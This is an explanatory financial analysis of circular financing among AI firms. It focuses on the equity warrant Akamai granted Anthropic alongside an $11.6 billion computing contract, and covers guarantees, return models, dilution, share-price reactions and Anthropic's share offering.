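Nvidia has guaranteed the value of the data centres rather than OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Under such a guarantee, the guarantor normally pays the difference if a property is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date. Nvidia would owe nothing merely because OpenAI missed a month's rent, but it could owe billions if OpenAI left and nobody else wanted the buildings, because their value would fall.

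OpenAI has secured up to about eight gigawatts at the site, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts are expected in 2028. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia through all these negotiations, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026. His successor inherits the signed guarantee but can decide whether Nvidia offers more.

### Warrants for guaranteeing a lease

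Google has received warrants for guaranteeing another company's rent. In August 2025 TeraWulf, which later leased its Kentucky campus to Anthropic, leased data centre space in New York State to Fluidstack, a young cloud company. TeraWulf had to borrow to build the space, and lenders had little evidence that Fluidstack could pay rent for ten years. Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, and in return TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy about 73 million shares, roughly 14% of the company.

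TeraWulf paid for the guarantee with stock because TeraWulf gained most directly from it. If lenders would charge 11% on a $1 billion construction loan without Google's guarantee and 7% with it, for example, TeraWulf would save $40 million a year in interest. Google had a second reason to help, since Fluidstack reportedly planned to install Google's own AI chips at the site.

Google's guarantee takes effect without any payment from Google to TeraWulf. The lenders provide the cash, Fluidstack pays rent to TeraWulf, and TeraWulf repays the lenders. Google has to pay only if Fluidstack defaults, in which case Google's TeraWulf warrants would probably also lose much of their value.

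| Arrangement | At the start | While the contract runs | If the customer or tenant can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys Anthropic's shares or notes | Amazon pays Anthropic | Anthropic pays Amazon for computing | Amazon loses sales, and its investment loses value |
| Akamai gives Anthropic a warrant | Neither pays the other for the warrant | Anthropic pays Akamai for computing, and again if it exercises | Akamai loses sales but may take back equity |
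| Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent for TeraWulf warrants | Lenders pay TeraWulf | Fluidstack pays TeraWulf, which repays the lenders | Google pays up to its limit, and its warrants lose value |

### The objection and the best reply

The argument against circular financing has three premises:

1. Support from suppliers leads AI developers to order more than they otherwise would.
2. The suppliers' reported revenue therefore overstates the demand that would exist without their help.
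3. Shares, loans and guarantees link the companies, so the failure of one causes losses at others.

Much of the money that AI companies invest in one another goes to their own customers or suppliers. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, covers 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. In 16.1% of the deals in which one AI company invested in another, the investor also bought from or sold to that company. Those deals accounted for 46.4% of the money.

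The second percentage overstates how much suppliers and customers invested, because Frost and colleagues counted a whole funding round if even one investor in it traded with the company. By that method, the entire $65 billion Series H would count as circular because of Micron alone, however little Micron invested.

The best defence of these investments, also from Frost and colleagues, is that a supplier knows its customer better than a bank does. A bank sees accounts that may be months old, while Amazon can see how many of its machines Anthropic is using today and how fast that number is growing. A bank that can't tell a strong borrower from a weak one may refuse both or charge both a high rate. A supplier can finance the strong one on fair terms, so a useful data centre gets built that would otherwise lack funding.

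This is a good argument for some supplier investment, though heavy use of machines doesn't show that the customer earns enough to pay for them. The supplier also wants the sale, which may make it too optimistic. At the IPO price, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $260 billion more than they had paid, which is more than Anthropic's minimum commitments to both of them. But that gain is mostly unrealized, and a fall in demand for AI would reduce it while also making Anthropic's bills harder to pay.

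The economist Dean Baker, a critic of these deals, accepts that a company may reasonably invest in a promising start-up that is also its customer. But he argues in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, either directly or indirectly, because their investments encouraged others to invest.

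### Whether the support inflates demand

Amazon and Google's $51 billion equals 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. Even if Anthropic spent all $51 billion on their computing, it would need to find the other 78% elsewhere. That supports Baker's claim about the direct contribution, but it also means the two suppliers can't be funding most of these orders by themselves.

The two suppliers' investments matter more in the early years, because they come before most of Anthropic's payments are due. Later, Anthropic will depend much more on revenue from its customers. Its minimum payments to the two suppliers average about $28 billion a year. Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, gives its latest quarterly revenue as $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate.

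Anthropic has many other commitments, however. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its October filing listed $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Francis counts $895 billion of leases and purchase commitments in a later version of the filing, with about half due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, or investors, including its suppliers, to keep providing money.

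Akamai's warrant doesn't relieve a shortage of cash, because Anthropic still has to pay the full $11.6 billion from its own funds. The first tranche is worth only about 1.4% of that amount. If Anthropic exercises the whole warrant, it will pay Akamai another $861.8 million. In the terms used by Frost and colleagues, a customer would then be financing its supplier, whereas the supplier was the investor in most of the circular relationships they found. The money probably won't help Akamai build the capacity, because Anthropic has good reason to wait until close to 2033 to exercise the warrant.

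The warrant could still enlarge an order slightly. Suppose Anthropic needs $2.8 billion of extra computing and can earn a tranche worth $84 million by ordering $3 billion. The larger order makes sense if the additional $200 million of capacity is worth at least $116 million to Anthropic. Anthropic can't sensibly waste more than the value of the tranche, which is only a few percent of the order.

### Whether revenue overstates demand

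An example shows why investors worry about a supplier's revenue from a customer it has invested in. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, and the customer spends that money on computing that costs the company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, but its cash has fallen by $6 billion, and it owns the shares. The profit is real if the shares are worth $10 billion, but if they turn out to be worthless, the company has spent $6 billion serving a customer that paid only with money the company had supplied.

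A supplier doesn't normally deduct such an investment from revenue, because it has bought something separate at a fair price. It may also report a profit when the customer's shares rise. Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its private holdings between January and September 2026, mostly on its Anthropic stock. By Francis's count, Nvidia's stakes in its customers had reached $99 billion by July, more than its revenue for the quarter.

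The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Some of the demand for Anthropic's products is visible, however. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most of that money presumably came from businesses that wanted to use Claude, even though Amazon and Google may have paid for part of Anthropic's computing.

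Akamai's accounts should overstate its sales much less than the accounts in the example do, because Akamai has to subtract the warrant's value from revenue and makes no investment in Anthropic from which it could record a gain. Some of the cash Anthropic pays Akamai may have come from Amazon, Google or Nvidia, but not because of the warrant, and the same would be true of the cash it pays any other supplier.

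### Whether losses would spread

The US Federal Reserve examined the financing of data centres in November 2026 and found that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) divides the total into more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. These are maximum amounts, and the companies will receive computing for much of the money, so $3 trillion is not an estimate of possible losses.

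The guarantees can spread losses from one company to another. If an AI developer stopped paying rent, its landlord could default on construction loans. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt. A guarantor such as Nvidia might have to cover some of the loss while its chip sales were falling and any shares it owned in the developer were losing value. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that a sell-off could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

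*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's findings, reports that strong cash flows had limited the big cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026. It also relays the Fed's concern that chip makers which guarantee customers' equipment and own their shares may be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show. *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) compares Nvidia's financing of its customers to a Jenga tower.

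Akamai's warrant does little to spread losses between the two companies. If Anthropic failed, Akamai would lose its largest cloud customer and could be left with equipment it had bought for the contract, but it would face the same loss without the warrant. It has not lent Anthropic money or guaranteed its debts. If Akamai failed, Anthropic would lose the value of the warrant or, if it had already exercised all of it, at most the $861.8 million it had paid. That is about 1% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic's IPO alone was due to raise.

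### Equity that rises with the order

Anthropic earns equity by placing orders, and news of an order can make that equity more valuable, as it did in September. In this one respect, the arrangement is circular. Novaknown calls the warrant "a particularly direct version of the reciprocal arrangements" that worry investors. That fairly describes the link between orders and equity, but it could mislead a reader about the cash, all of which goes to Akamai.

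Suppose the first tranche has vested and Akamai's shares are at $120. Anthropic orders another $3 billion of computing, which earns it the second tranche, and the news lifts the shares by 10% to $132. The first tranche rises in value by about $37 million. Anthropic could also exercise the second immediately for a gain of $32 million. The order has brought Anthropic $69 million in total, or 2.3% of the $3 billion it has promised to spend.

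Anthropic would therefore lose heavily if it ordered computing it didn't need just to lift Akamai's share price. The shares would have to rise from $111.33 to about $757 before Anthropic's gain on the two tranches matched the cost of a $3 billion order. AMD's one-cent warrants create a much stronger incentive to over-order.

The effect on the share price may not last, either. Akamai's shares had lost all of their September gain by early November. To benefit from the gain, Anthropic would have needed investors to stay enthusiastic until its first tranche vested, probably more than a year later.

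## What the warrant and the contract mean for Akamai

Akamai won an $11.6 billion order by giving Anthropic a first tranche of equity worth roughly $168 million. The equity is worth little compared with the contract's revenue, but it may take a quarter to a half of the value the contract creates for shareholders. Akamai must first spend about $5.5 billion on equipment, and it expects only a moderate return on that money.

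### The revenue Akamai expects

Akamai expects its cloud infrastructure revenue to more than double in 2027, to between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, according to Lincoln. It forecasts that total revenue will grow 17% to 22% that year, to between $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion, and exceed $7 billion in 2028. These forecasts don't depend on the optional $9 billion from Anthropic.

The September contract will contribute little in 2027 because service starts late that year. The three earlier contracts together average about $457 million a year, and the whole cloud business was earning at a rate of $436 million a year in the third quarter of 2026. Even if both figures are counted in full, ignoring any overlap, Akamai needs at least another $200 million to reach the bottom of its 2027 range.

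Ed McGowan, the finance chief, expects only 25% to 30% of the 2027 revenue in the first half of the year. To reach the midpoint of the forecast, cloud revenue would have to average more than $420 million a quarter in the second half, about four times the recent level. Leighton compared the delays on two of Akamai's other cloud deals to the last small jobs on a building site and said the forecast allowed for more delays.

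The 2028 forecast is higher than the signed contracts alone would support. The large contracts signed in 2026 should bring in about $2.2 billion a year at full rate. Added to 2026 revenue of about $4.45 billion, that makes $6.65 billion. If security kept growing by 9% a year and delivery kept shrinking by 3%, the two together would add about $370 million by 2028, for a total just above $7 billion. But McGowan cautioned that the contracts will still be building up during 2028, so Akamai must also be counting on growth from other cloud customers.

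### Whether the return covers the equity

Management estimates an after-tax internal rate of return of about 13% on this year's large deals. That is the yearly return Akamai would earn on the money it puts in, allowing for when cash goes out and comes in. Lincoln does not mention whether the estimate counts the warrant. It probably doesn't, since companies usually calculate such returns from cash flows, and issuing a warrant uses no cash.

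A simple model of the September contract shows how much difference the warrant makes. It applies the margins Akamai expects on all of this year's deals to this one contract:

- Akamai spends $5.5 billion just before service begins.
- Anthropic pays $1.66 billion a year for seven years.
- After running costs, Akamai keeps 75% of each payment, or $1.24 billion a year.
- Operating profit, after the cost of wearing out the equipment, is 30% of revenue. Akamai pays 20% tax on it, or about $100 million a year.

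This leaves $1.14 billion a year and a return of about 12.2%, close to management's figure. Treating the first tranche as another $168 million of initial cost lowers the return to about 11.1%.

One percentage point matters because the contract returns only slightly more than the cost of capital. If investors require 10% a year, the seven years of payments are worth $338 million more than the equipment costs, and the first tranche takes half of that surplus. If they require 8%, the surplus is $687 million and the tranche takes a quarter.

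The later tranches could be a worse bargain for Akamai's shareholders. On the same terms, a further $3 billion order would create about $87 million of value at a required return of 10%, but the tranche Anthropic would earn is worth about $84 million, leaving shareholders with about $3 million. Akamai therefore needs a better price on those orders, which the companies have yet to negotiate.

The model may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that the equipment has no value after seven years and that Anthropic doesn't renew. It also leaves out any customers Akamai wins because Anthropic chose it.

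McGowan said that many of the other large deals under discussion offer significantly higher returns, because those customers want less capacity or a shorter commitment. Anthropic therefore seems to have received a lower price for its large order as well as the equity. Akamai still benefited if Anthropic would have gone elsewhere without the warrant, but if Anthropic would have signed anyway, Akamai got nothing in return for the first tranche. Anthropic signed the May contract without equity, but the September contract is more than six times as large, and Anthropic could bargain harder over it.

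### Paying for the equipment

The $5.5 billion is about twice the value of all the property and equipment on Akamai's balance sheet in June 2026. Akamai's capital spending rose from 19% of revenue in the first half of the year to 41% in the third quarter. For the fourth quarter, Akamai forecast capital spending of $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion, more than twice its expected revenue. About $1.7 billion of that is to buy memory and other components early for the Anthropic contract.

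The Reuters report on KSL adds that Akamai separately authorized the electronics manufacturer Jabil to buy about $1.7 billion of memory under an existing agreement. Akamai plans to pay the same amount for components in the fourth quarter, and both sums cover memory, so adding them may count the same purchases twice. If the purchases are separate, Akamai has taken on far more spending before service begins.

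Management plans to fund the expansion through 2028, and repay the convertible notes that fall due in 2027, mainly from existing cash and operating cash flow. It may add some financing. Akamai had about $4.6 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and its operations had brought in $639 million in six months. A rough budget from then until the end of 2028 looks like this:

| Item | Amount |
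|---|---|
| Cash and securities, June 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| Operating cash flow for two and a half years at the recent rate | $3.2 billion |
| Equipment for the September contract | −$5.5 billion |
| Convertible notes due in 2027 | −$1.15 billion |
| Other capital spending at the rate of early 2026 | −$2.1 billion |
| Shortfall | −$0.9 billion |

The budget leaves out share buybacks and some of the equipment for the other large contracts. Counting these would widen the gap, though cash from the new contracts, which the budget also leaves out, could close it. At full rate those contracts should bring in about $1.65 billion a year after running costs, so the plan can work, but only if they start roughly on time.

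Akamai may have limited room to borrow. Boardroom Alpha's *Akamai Technologies Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that in May its lenders raised the limit on its debt to 4.75 times yearly earnings for the periods ending in June and September 2026. Akamai's $7.6 billion of notes came to about 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, based on four times the quarterly figure of $416 million in StockStory's *Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). The official ratio may have been lower, because lenders often subtract some cash from the debt when applying such a limit.

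### Pressure on margins

Akamai has to pay for data centres before customers pay to use them. McGowan said the operating margin could reach its low point in the first half of 2027, at about one percentage point below the current 25%. He also expects lease accounting to take one to two points off margins that year without using cash, because companies normally record rent evenly from the day they take over a building, even if the landlord charges little or nothing in the first months.

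The 25% figure excludes the cost of paying employees in stock, among other things. StockStory's *Why Akamai (AKAM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) reports that the operating margin under standard accounting rules was 7.3% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 14.5% a year earlier. That fall came before the September contract. For the whole of 2026, Akamai expects adjusted earnings of $6.47 to $6.68 a share, down from the $7.12 that Akamai (2026) reported for 2025.

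Shareholders may therefore see lower profits for a year or more before the contract starts to raise them. The September contract would earn about $500 million a year in operating profit at its full rate, assuming the 30% operating margin that management expects on the new deals.

### The warrant and Akamai's other sources of dilution

Akamai's May 2026 convertible notes cover more than twice as many shares as Anthropic's warrant, but they are less likely to dilute shareholders. Akamai sold the notes, which pay no interest, partly to fund its cloud expansion (Akamai, 2026). It raised $3.5 billion before costs, including the extra notes that the banks had an option to buy. Half the notes fall due in 2030 and convert at $201.41 a share, and the rest fall due in 2032 and convert at $190.81.

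When a note is converted, Akamai will repay the original amount in cash and can use shares only for the value above that. If the stock were at $250, the notes would be worth about $965 million more than their original amount, which Akamai could cover with 3.9 million shares. Akamai has also bought hedges from banks, which should give it back about as much as it owes noteholders above the original amount.

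Akamai reduced the cost of the hedges by selling the banks warrants on the same number of shares for $657 million in cash. Unlike Anthropic, the banks don't have to order anything to earn the shares. Akamai did not state the exercise price in its announcement, but companies normally set it above the price at which the notes convert.

| Source | Common shares covered | Percentage of June 2026 shares | When it dilutes shareholders |
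|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warrant | 7.7 million | 5.4% | Above $111.33, on the part Anthropic has earned |
| May 2026 notes | 17.9 million | 12.4% | Above $190.81 or $201.41, with the hedges offsetting it |
| Warrants sold to banks with those notes | 17.9 million | 12.4% | Above an exercise price that is probably higher still |

At a share price of $150, only Anthropic's warrant would dilute shareholders. At $250, the banks' warrants might too, depending on their exercise price. The banks' warrants could cost shareholders more than Anthropic's, but only if the stock rose much more.

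The hedges also provide a check on the warrant's value because, like the warrant, they are rights to buy Akamai stock. Akamai paid about $50 for each share they cover, which implies volatility of about 46% at a 4% interest rate. At that volatility, Anthropic's whole warrant was worth about $460 million when issued, compared with the earlier estimate of $420 million.

Akamai's employee stock plans dilute shareholders faster than Anthropic's warrant could. In the first half of 2026 Akamai issued about 3.7 million shares through these plans, nearly half of what Anthropic could receive over seven years. It bought back five million shares in the same period. Akamai may not be able to keep buying back shares like this while it pays for the new equipment, so investors could notice dilution from the stock plans and the warrant more than before.

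### How investors reacted

Akamai's shares rose 22% in after-hours trading on September 24 but had lost part of that gain by morning. *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* (Moadel, 2026) gives a price of $127.49 on September 25, up 15%, which implies a close of about $111 before the announcement. CoreWeave rose only 1%, as did Cloudflare, another web delivery and security company, so investors were responding to Akamai's own news.

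| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | $141.34 | Akamai set the terms of its convertible notes |
| June 5 | $149.32 | The shares fell 6% that day |
| August 7 | $110.50 | Akamai had reported its second-quarter results |
| September 24 | About $111 | Last close before the Anthropic announcement |
| September 25, morning | $127.49 | Investors had learned of the contract and warrant |
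| November 6 | $83.09 | Akamai had reported its third-quarter results |
| November 9 | $80.29 | Several analysts had cut their price targets |

The June price comes from FinancialContent's *Akamai Technologies (Nasdaq:AKAM) Stock Quote* (2026). The last price, the most recent found, comes from the German share-price site AktienCheck.

The gain on September 25 added about $2.4 billion to Akamai's market value. That is seven times the $338 million surplus in the simple model, so investors must have expected much more than the contract. They may have counted on the extra $9 billion or on similar orders from other AI developers. They may also have decided that Akamai deserved a higher price as an AI company than as a web delivery company.

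By November 9 the shares were 28% below their price before the announcement. Third-quarter profit doesn't explain the fall, since adjusted earnings were $1.77 a share, ten cents more than analysts had expected, according to Wallace (2026) in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results*. Akamai's fourth-quarter forecast had a midpoint of $1.60, slightly below the analysts' average of $1.63 reported by Kearing. Investors had also just learned how much Akamai would spend before the new revenue arrived. The warrant itself can hardly have caused the fall, since it burdens shareholders less as the stock drops.

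### Management's reasons and analysts' doubts

Leighton has given only a general reason for the warrant, telling Bloomberg that it helped bring the two companies together. On the contract, Riley quotes his hope that Akamai will become "the infrastructure provider for secure and responsible AI applications and workloads". Akamai may have accepted a lower return partly because a well-known AI developer is a useful customer to show to others. Paying in equity also saved cash when equipment spending was about to peak.

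Jacob Bourne, the Emarketer analyst, told Reuters that the potential stake could be read as a sign of confidence that AI would keep driving demand for cloud services. The contract is better evidence of that confidence than the warrant, because Anthropic promised to spend $11.6 billion on computing but paid no cash for the warrant and can let it expire. Buying Akamai shares at the market price would have been a much clearer sign of confidence than accepting the warrant.

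Analysts were fairly positive before the November results. Garza (2026) counts 12 "buy" ratings among 24 analysts, with nine "hold" and two "sell", in *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Has Consensus Target Price of $146.00*. Afterwards they disagreed widely. KeyCorp only lowered its target from $195 to $175 and still recommended the shares, according to Johansen (2026) in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price Target Lowered at KeyCorp*. Kearing reports that the investment bank Baird cut its target from $140 to $92 and kept a neutral rating.

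An analyst's view of the deal depends largely on how far they trust forecasts for 2028. Moadel and Nordqvist also raise concerns that would exist without the warrant. Moadel warns that the capital spending comes before the revenue and could squeeze margins. Nordqvist similarly says Akamai has to turn its components into working capacity without letting construction costs overwhelm the return.

### Depending on one customer

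Anthropic accounts for $13.4 billion, or 94%, of the $14.2 billion in large cloud commitments that Akamai disclosed in 2026. At full rate, its two contracts would bring in about $1.9 billion a year, or 27% of the $7 billion in revenue that Akamai hopes to exceed in 2028. The later tranches of the warrant reward Anthropic for ordering the extra $9 billion. If it did so over seven years, its share of revenue would rise to nearly 40%, making Akamai more dependent on it.

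Two terms of the deal protect Akamai against particular losses. The first is the contract's price adjustment for components. Akamai had secured about 70% of the hardware it needed by November. If the rest would cost $1.65 billion and its price rose by 20%, Akamai would pay another $330 million. Without the adjustment, that increase would eliminate nearly all of the contract's $338 million surplus at a 10% required return. The adjustment could therefore be worth more to Akamai than the first tranche costs it.

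The adjustment doesn't cover idle machines or late revenue. It also works by raising Anthropic's bill, which does little to help Akamai if Anthropic is already struggling to pay.

The other protection is the clawback, Akamai's right to take back equity after missed payments. It discourages Anthropic from withholding payments it can afford, but it wouldn't replace the lost cash if Anthropic were unable to pay.

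If Anthropic paid in full for two years and then stopped, Akamai would have received $3.3 billion and kept about $2.5 billion after running costs, leaving $3.0 billion of the equipment's cost still to recover. If Anthropic had exercised the first tranche, Akamai could take back shares worth $249 million at the November 9 price, about 8% of the unrecovered cost. The shares would probably be worth less by then, because Akamai would have lost its largest cloud customer. If Anthropic hadn't exercised the tranche, Akamai could only cancel Anthropic's right to buy the shares.

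Akamai could still sue for the rest of the contract. But if Anthropic went bankrupt, US law would generally let it abandon the contract, and Akamai would have to claim its losses alongside other unsecured creditors. Akamai would do better to find new users for the machines. Ordinary processors suit many more customers than AI chips, so it could probably rent out some of the capacity. But if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI had collapsed, other suppliers would also be trying to rent out unused machines, and rents would fall. If Anthropic pays in full, Akamai needs almost four and a half years of service to recover what it spent on the equipment, before tax.

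## What the warrant means for Anthropic

Anthropic paid no cash for the warrant and never has to exercise it. The warrant is also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The first tranche had an estimated value of $168 million when Akamai granted it, which is less than one day's revenue.

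### What Anthropic gains

The warrant lets Anthropic profit when its own orders push up Akamai's share price. On the morning of September 25, with the shares at $127.49, the first tranche would have yielded $50 million on immediate exercise if it had already vested. If Anthropic had instead bought Akamai shares on the stock exchange while negotiating the contract in confidence, it would have risked breaking US insider-trading law, because the sellers would not have known about the order. Akamai, by contrast, knew as much about the order as Anthropic did when it granted the warrant.

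By early November the September gain had gone, but Anthropic has until 2033 to wait for another.

At the values estimated for September 2026, the discount would grow as Anthropic ordered more, from 1.4% on the September contract to an average of 2.0% over the full $20.6 billion. A price cut of the same value would have been safer, since it would save Anthropic money whatever happened to Akamai's shares. But Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so it can easily bear the uncertainty.

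Exercising the whole warrant would cost less than 1% of Anthropic's $131 billion. Unless its finances worsen greatly by 2033, Anthropic won't have to let a profitable warrant expire for lack of money.

### What it does not gain

The warrant gives Anthropic very little influence over Akamai. Cape Fear Advisors and Novaknown mention no board seat in their accounts of its terms, and non-voting shares wouldn't allow Anthropic to elect a director.

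The warrant also does not entitle Anthropic to any computing capacity. Anthropic's right to capacity comes from the contract and covers only what it has already ordered. Suppose that in 2029 Akamai has room for one more large customer, and a rival AI developer offers terms that would earn Akamai $300 million more in profit than Anthropic's offer. Anthropic could not stop Akamai from accepting, even if it owned 5.1% of the company. Its share of the extra profit would be about $15 million, which would be poor compensation if it needed the capacity.

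If a competitor bought Akamai, the computing contract would normally bind the new owner, but Anthropic would have had no vote on the sale.

### Where to place the next $3 billion

The warrant gives Anthropic an incentive to buy its next block of computing from Akamai, and the size of that incentive depends on Akamai's share price. Suppose Anthropic wants another $3 billion of capacity in September 2028, when the warrant has five years left, and has placed no extra orders before then. The table shows the value of the tranche Anthropic would earn, calculated using the Black–Scholes formula with 40% volatility and 4% interest. The last column shows how far another supplier would have to undercut Akamai to cancel the benefit.

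| Akamai share price | Value of the tranche | Rival's break-even price | Price advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $38 million | $2.96 billion | 1.3% |
| $111.33 | $71 million | $2.93 billion | 2.4% |
| $150 | $119 million | $2.88 billion | 4.0% |
| $200 | $187 million | $2.81 billion | 6.2% |

Ordinary negotiation can easily produce differences of this size. Large cloud companies routinely take tens of percent off their list prices for customers that commit for one to three years. Akamai and Anthropic have yet to agree on the price, so Akamai could also recover part of the tranche's value by charging more.

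If Akamai's shares rose 5% from $111.33 on news of the order and stayed there, Anthropic would gain about $19 million more on its first two tranches. A rival would then have to be 3.0% cheaper than Akamai, instead of 2.4%.

A delay could cancel the warrant's benefit, as could a lower price elsewhere. Suppose the $3 billion covers five years of computing, at $600 million a year, and Anthropic expects the capacity to be worth 25% more than it costs, a gain of $150 million a year. If Akamai delivered six months later than another supplier, Anthropic would lose $75 million of that gain, slightly more than the tranche is worth at $111.33.

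The warrant gives Anthropic a much stronger incentive to spend more with Akamai when it is close to a threshold. If Anthropic had already committed an extra $2.5 billion, the next $500 million would earn it the whole tranche. At a share price of $111.33, the tranche would be worth 14% of that $500 million order, and few of Akamai's rivals could match that on price.

The warrant is unlikely to determine where Anthropic buys several billion dollars of computing, but it could determine where it places a smaller order. It could also encourage Anthropic to combine purchases it would otherwise have divided among suppliers.

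### If demand for AI weakens

The warrant does not protect Anthropic against a collapse in demand for AI. Anthropic would then sell less but still owe Akamai for seven years of processors. Computing would probably become cheaper elsewhere while Anthropic kept paying the prices it agreed to in 2026. Akamai's shares would probably fall too, leaving the warrant worth little when Anthropic most needed money.

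Anthropic's loss on the warrant itself would still be small. Unless it had exercised early, it would lose only a discount of about 2%.

The warrant also protects Anthropic slightly against the opposite problem, a shortage of processors. In a shortage, Akamai could charge new customers more, and its shares would probably rise. Anthropic would pay more for new capacity but gain on its warrant. Even at $200 a share, though, the gain on a fully vested warrant would cover less than 1% of Anthropic's average yearly bill for leases and purchase commitments to the end of 2030.

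The warrant would be more useful to Anthropic if AI thrived but Anthropic's own models lost customers to competitors. Akamai could then prosper by serving those competitors, and Anthropic would own something valuable while its main business shrank. But if Anthropic fell far enough behind to miss its payments, Akamai could claw back the equity.

The two companies do not always do well at the same time. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, ten days after Akamai's had fallen to $80.29, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. A lasting slump in AI would be much more likely to hurt both companies, and these few weeks are weak evidence of how they would fare in one.

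### Anthropic's filings and its share offering

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the US public. Mowshowitz puts the computing commitments in the filing at roughly $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives about the same total. The two Akamai contracts are worth $13.4 billion, or 1.7% of that amount.

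That difference in scale affects what each company has to disclose. US rules require a company to file its material contracts, but generally exempt those made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends heavily on them. Akamai filed the warrant because it was issuing new stock, and the contract was more than twice its yearly revenue. Anthropic could more easily treat the same contract as one supply agreement among many. Published accounts of the warrant's terms draw on Akamai's filing and announcement, and Anthropic's reasons for wanting equity are not publicly known.

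The S-1 suggests that Anthropic can pay Akamai's bills for now. Parekh notes that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, and Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also recorded a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to the rising value of its stock, which forced it to revalue its convertible notes. A $100 million change in the value of the Akamai warrant would barely show in its accounts beside a loss of that size.

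Anthropic has since completed its share offering. On November 10, it proposed to sell about 801 million shares, with existing shareholders selling another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The final price was $83. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at just over $97.

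The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. At $83 a share, that would be about 980 million shares, so Anthropic appears to have enlarged the offering after November 10. As a listed company, it must now publish regular accounts. It could describe the warrant in its first annual report, due by about the end of March 2027, if it considers the warrant important enough.

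### Why this contract carried equity

Cape Fear Advisors argues that Akamai gave Anthropic equity in exchange for a long commitment, and that in this deal "the customer had to be paid to commit". It bases the argument on a comparison with Anthropic's SpaceX arrangement, which costs about $1.25 billion a month and carries no equity. The investment firm inter.capital reports that the SpaceX contract nominally runs to May 2029 and could bring SpaceX up to $45 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the size of the order can't explain why Akamai gave equity.

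The comparison is weaker evidence against the size explanation than it seems, because it uses yearly spending rather than the amount Anthropic has promised. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, so at any time it is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion. At the start, when neither side could leave for three months, it was committed to at most about $7.5 billion. Anthropic promised Akamai $11.6 billion, which makes the September contract the larger commitment. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a commitment's length from the effect of its size.

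Anthropic's other contracts help to separate them:

| Contract | Average per year | Length | Committed amount | Equity for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $15 billion | To May 2029, with exit on 90 days' notice | About $3.75 billion at any time | None |
| Akamai, May | $257 million | 7 years | $1.8 billion | None |
| Akamai, September | $1.66 billion | 7 years | $11.6 billion | Up to about 5% |
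| TeraWulf | About $950 million | 20 years | About $19 billion | None reported |

The May contract is the clearest counterexample to the length explanation. Anthropic's 20-year lease with TeraWulf is also evidence against it, since Riley describes the lease without mentioning any equity for Anthropic.

Anthropic earns the warrant's last three tranches by committing to spend money with Akamai, and the published schedule sets no minimum number of years. A two-year order for $3 billion would apparently earn as many shares as a seven-year order of the same size. AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta similarly reward the quantity of chips bought, regardless of how long the relationship lasts.

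Suppliers may still grant equity only when the contract is long. Akamai has to spend $5.5 billion before it can serve the September contract, and it would be reckless to spend that for a customer that could leave in 90 days. SpaceX, by contrast, was renting out an existing data centre and could look for another tenant if Anthropic left. A supplier that builds for one customer needs a long commitment, but the May contract shows that it can sometimes get one without giving stock.

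The size of the order relative to the supplier distinguishes the two Akamai contracts much better. The May contract was worth about 40% of the revenue Akamai expected for 2026, and the September contract about 260%. An order that large could transform the business, so Akamai had good reason to offer an incentive to win it. This explanation also fits the tranche sizes, because Akamai gives more stock as Anthropic commits more money.

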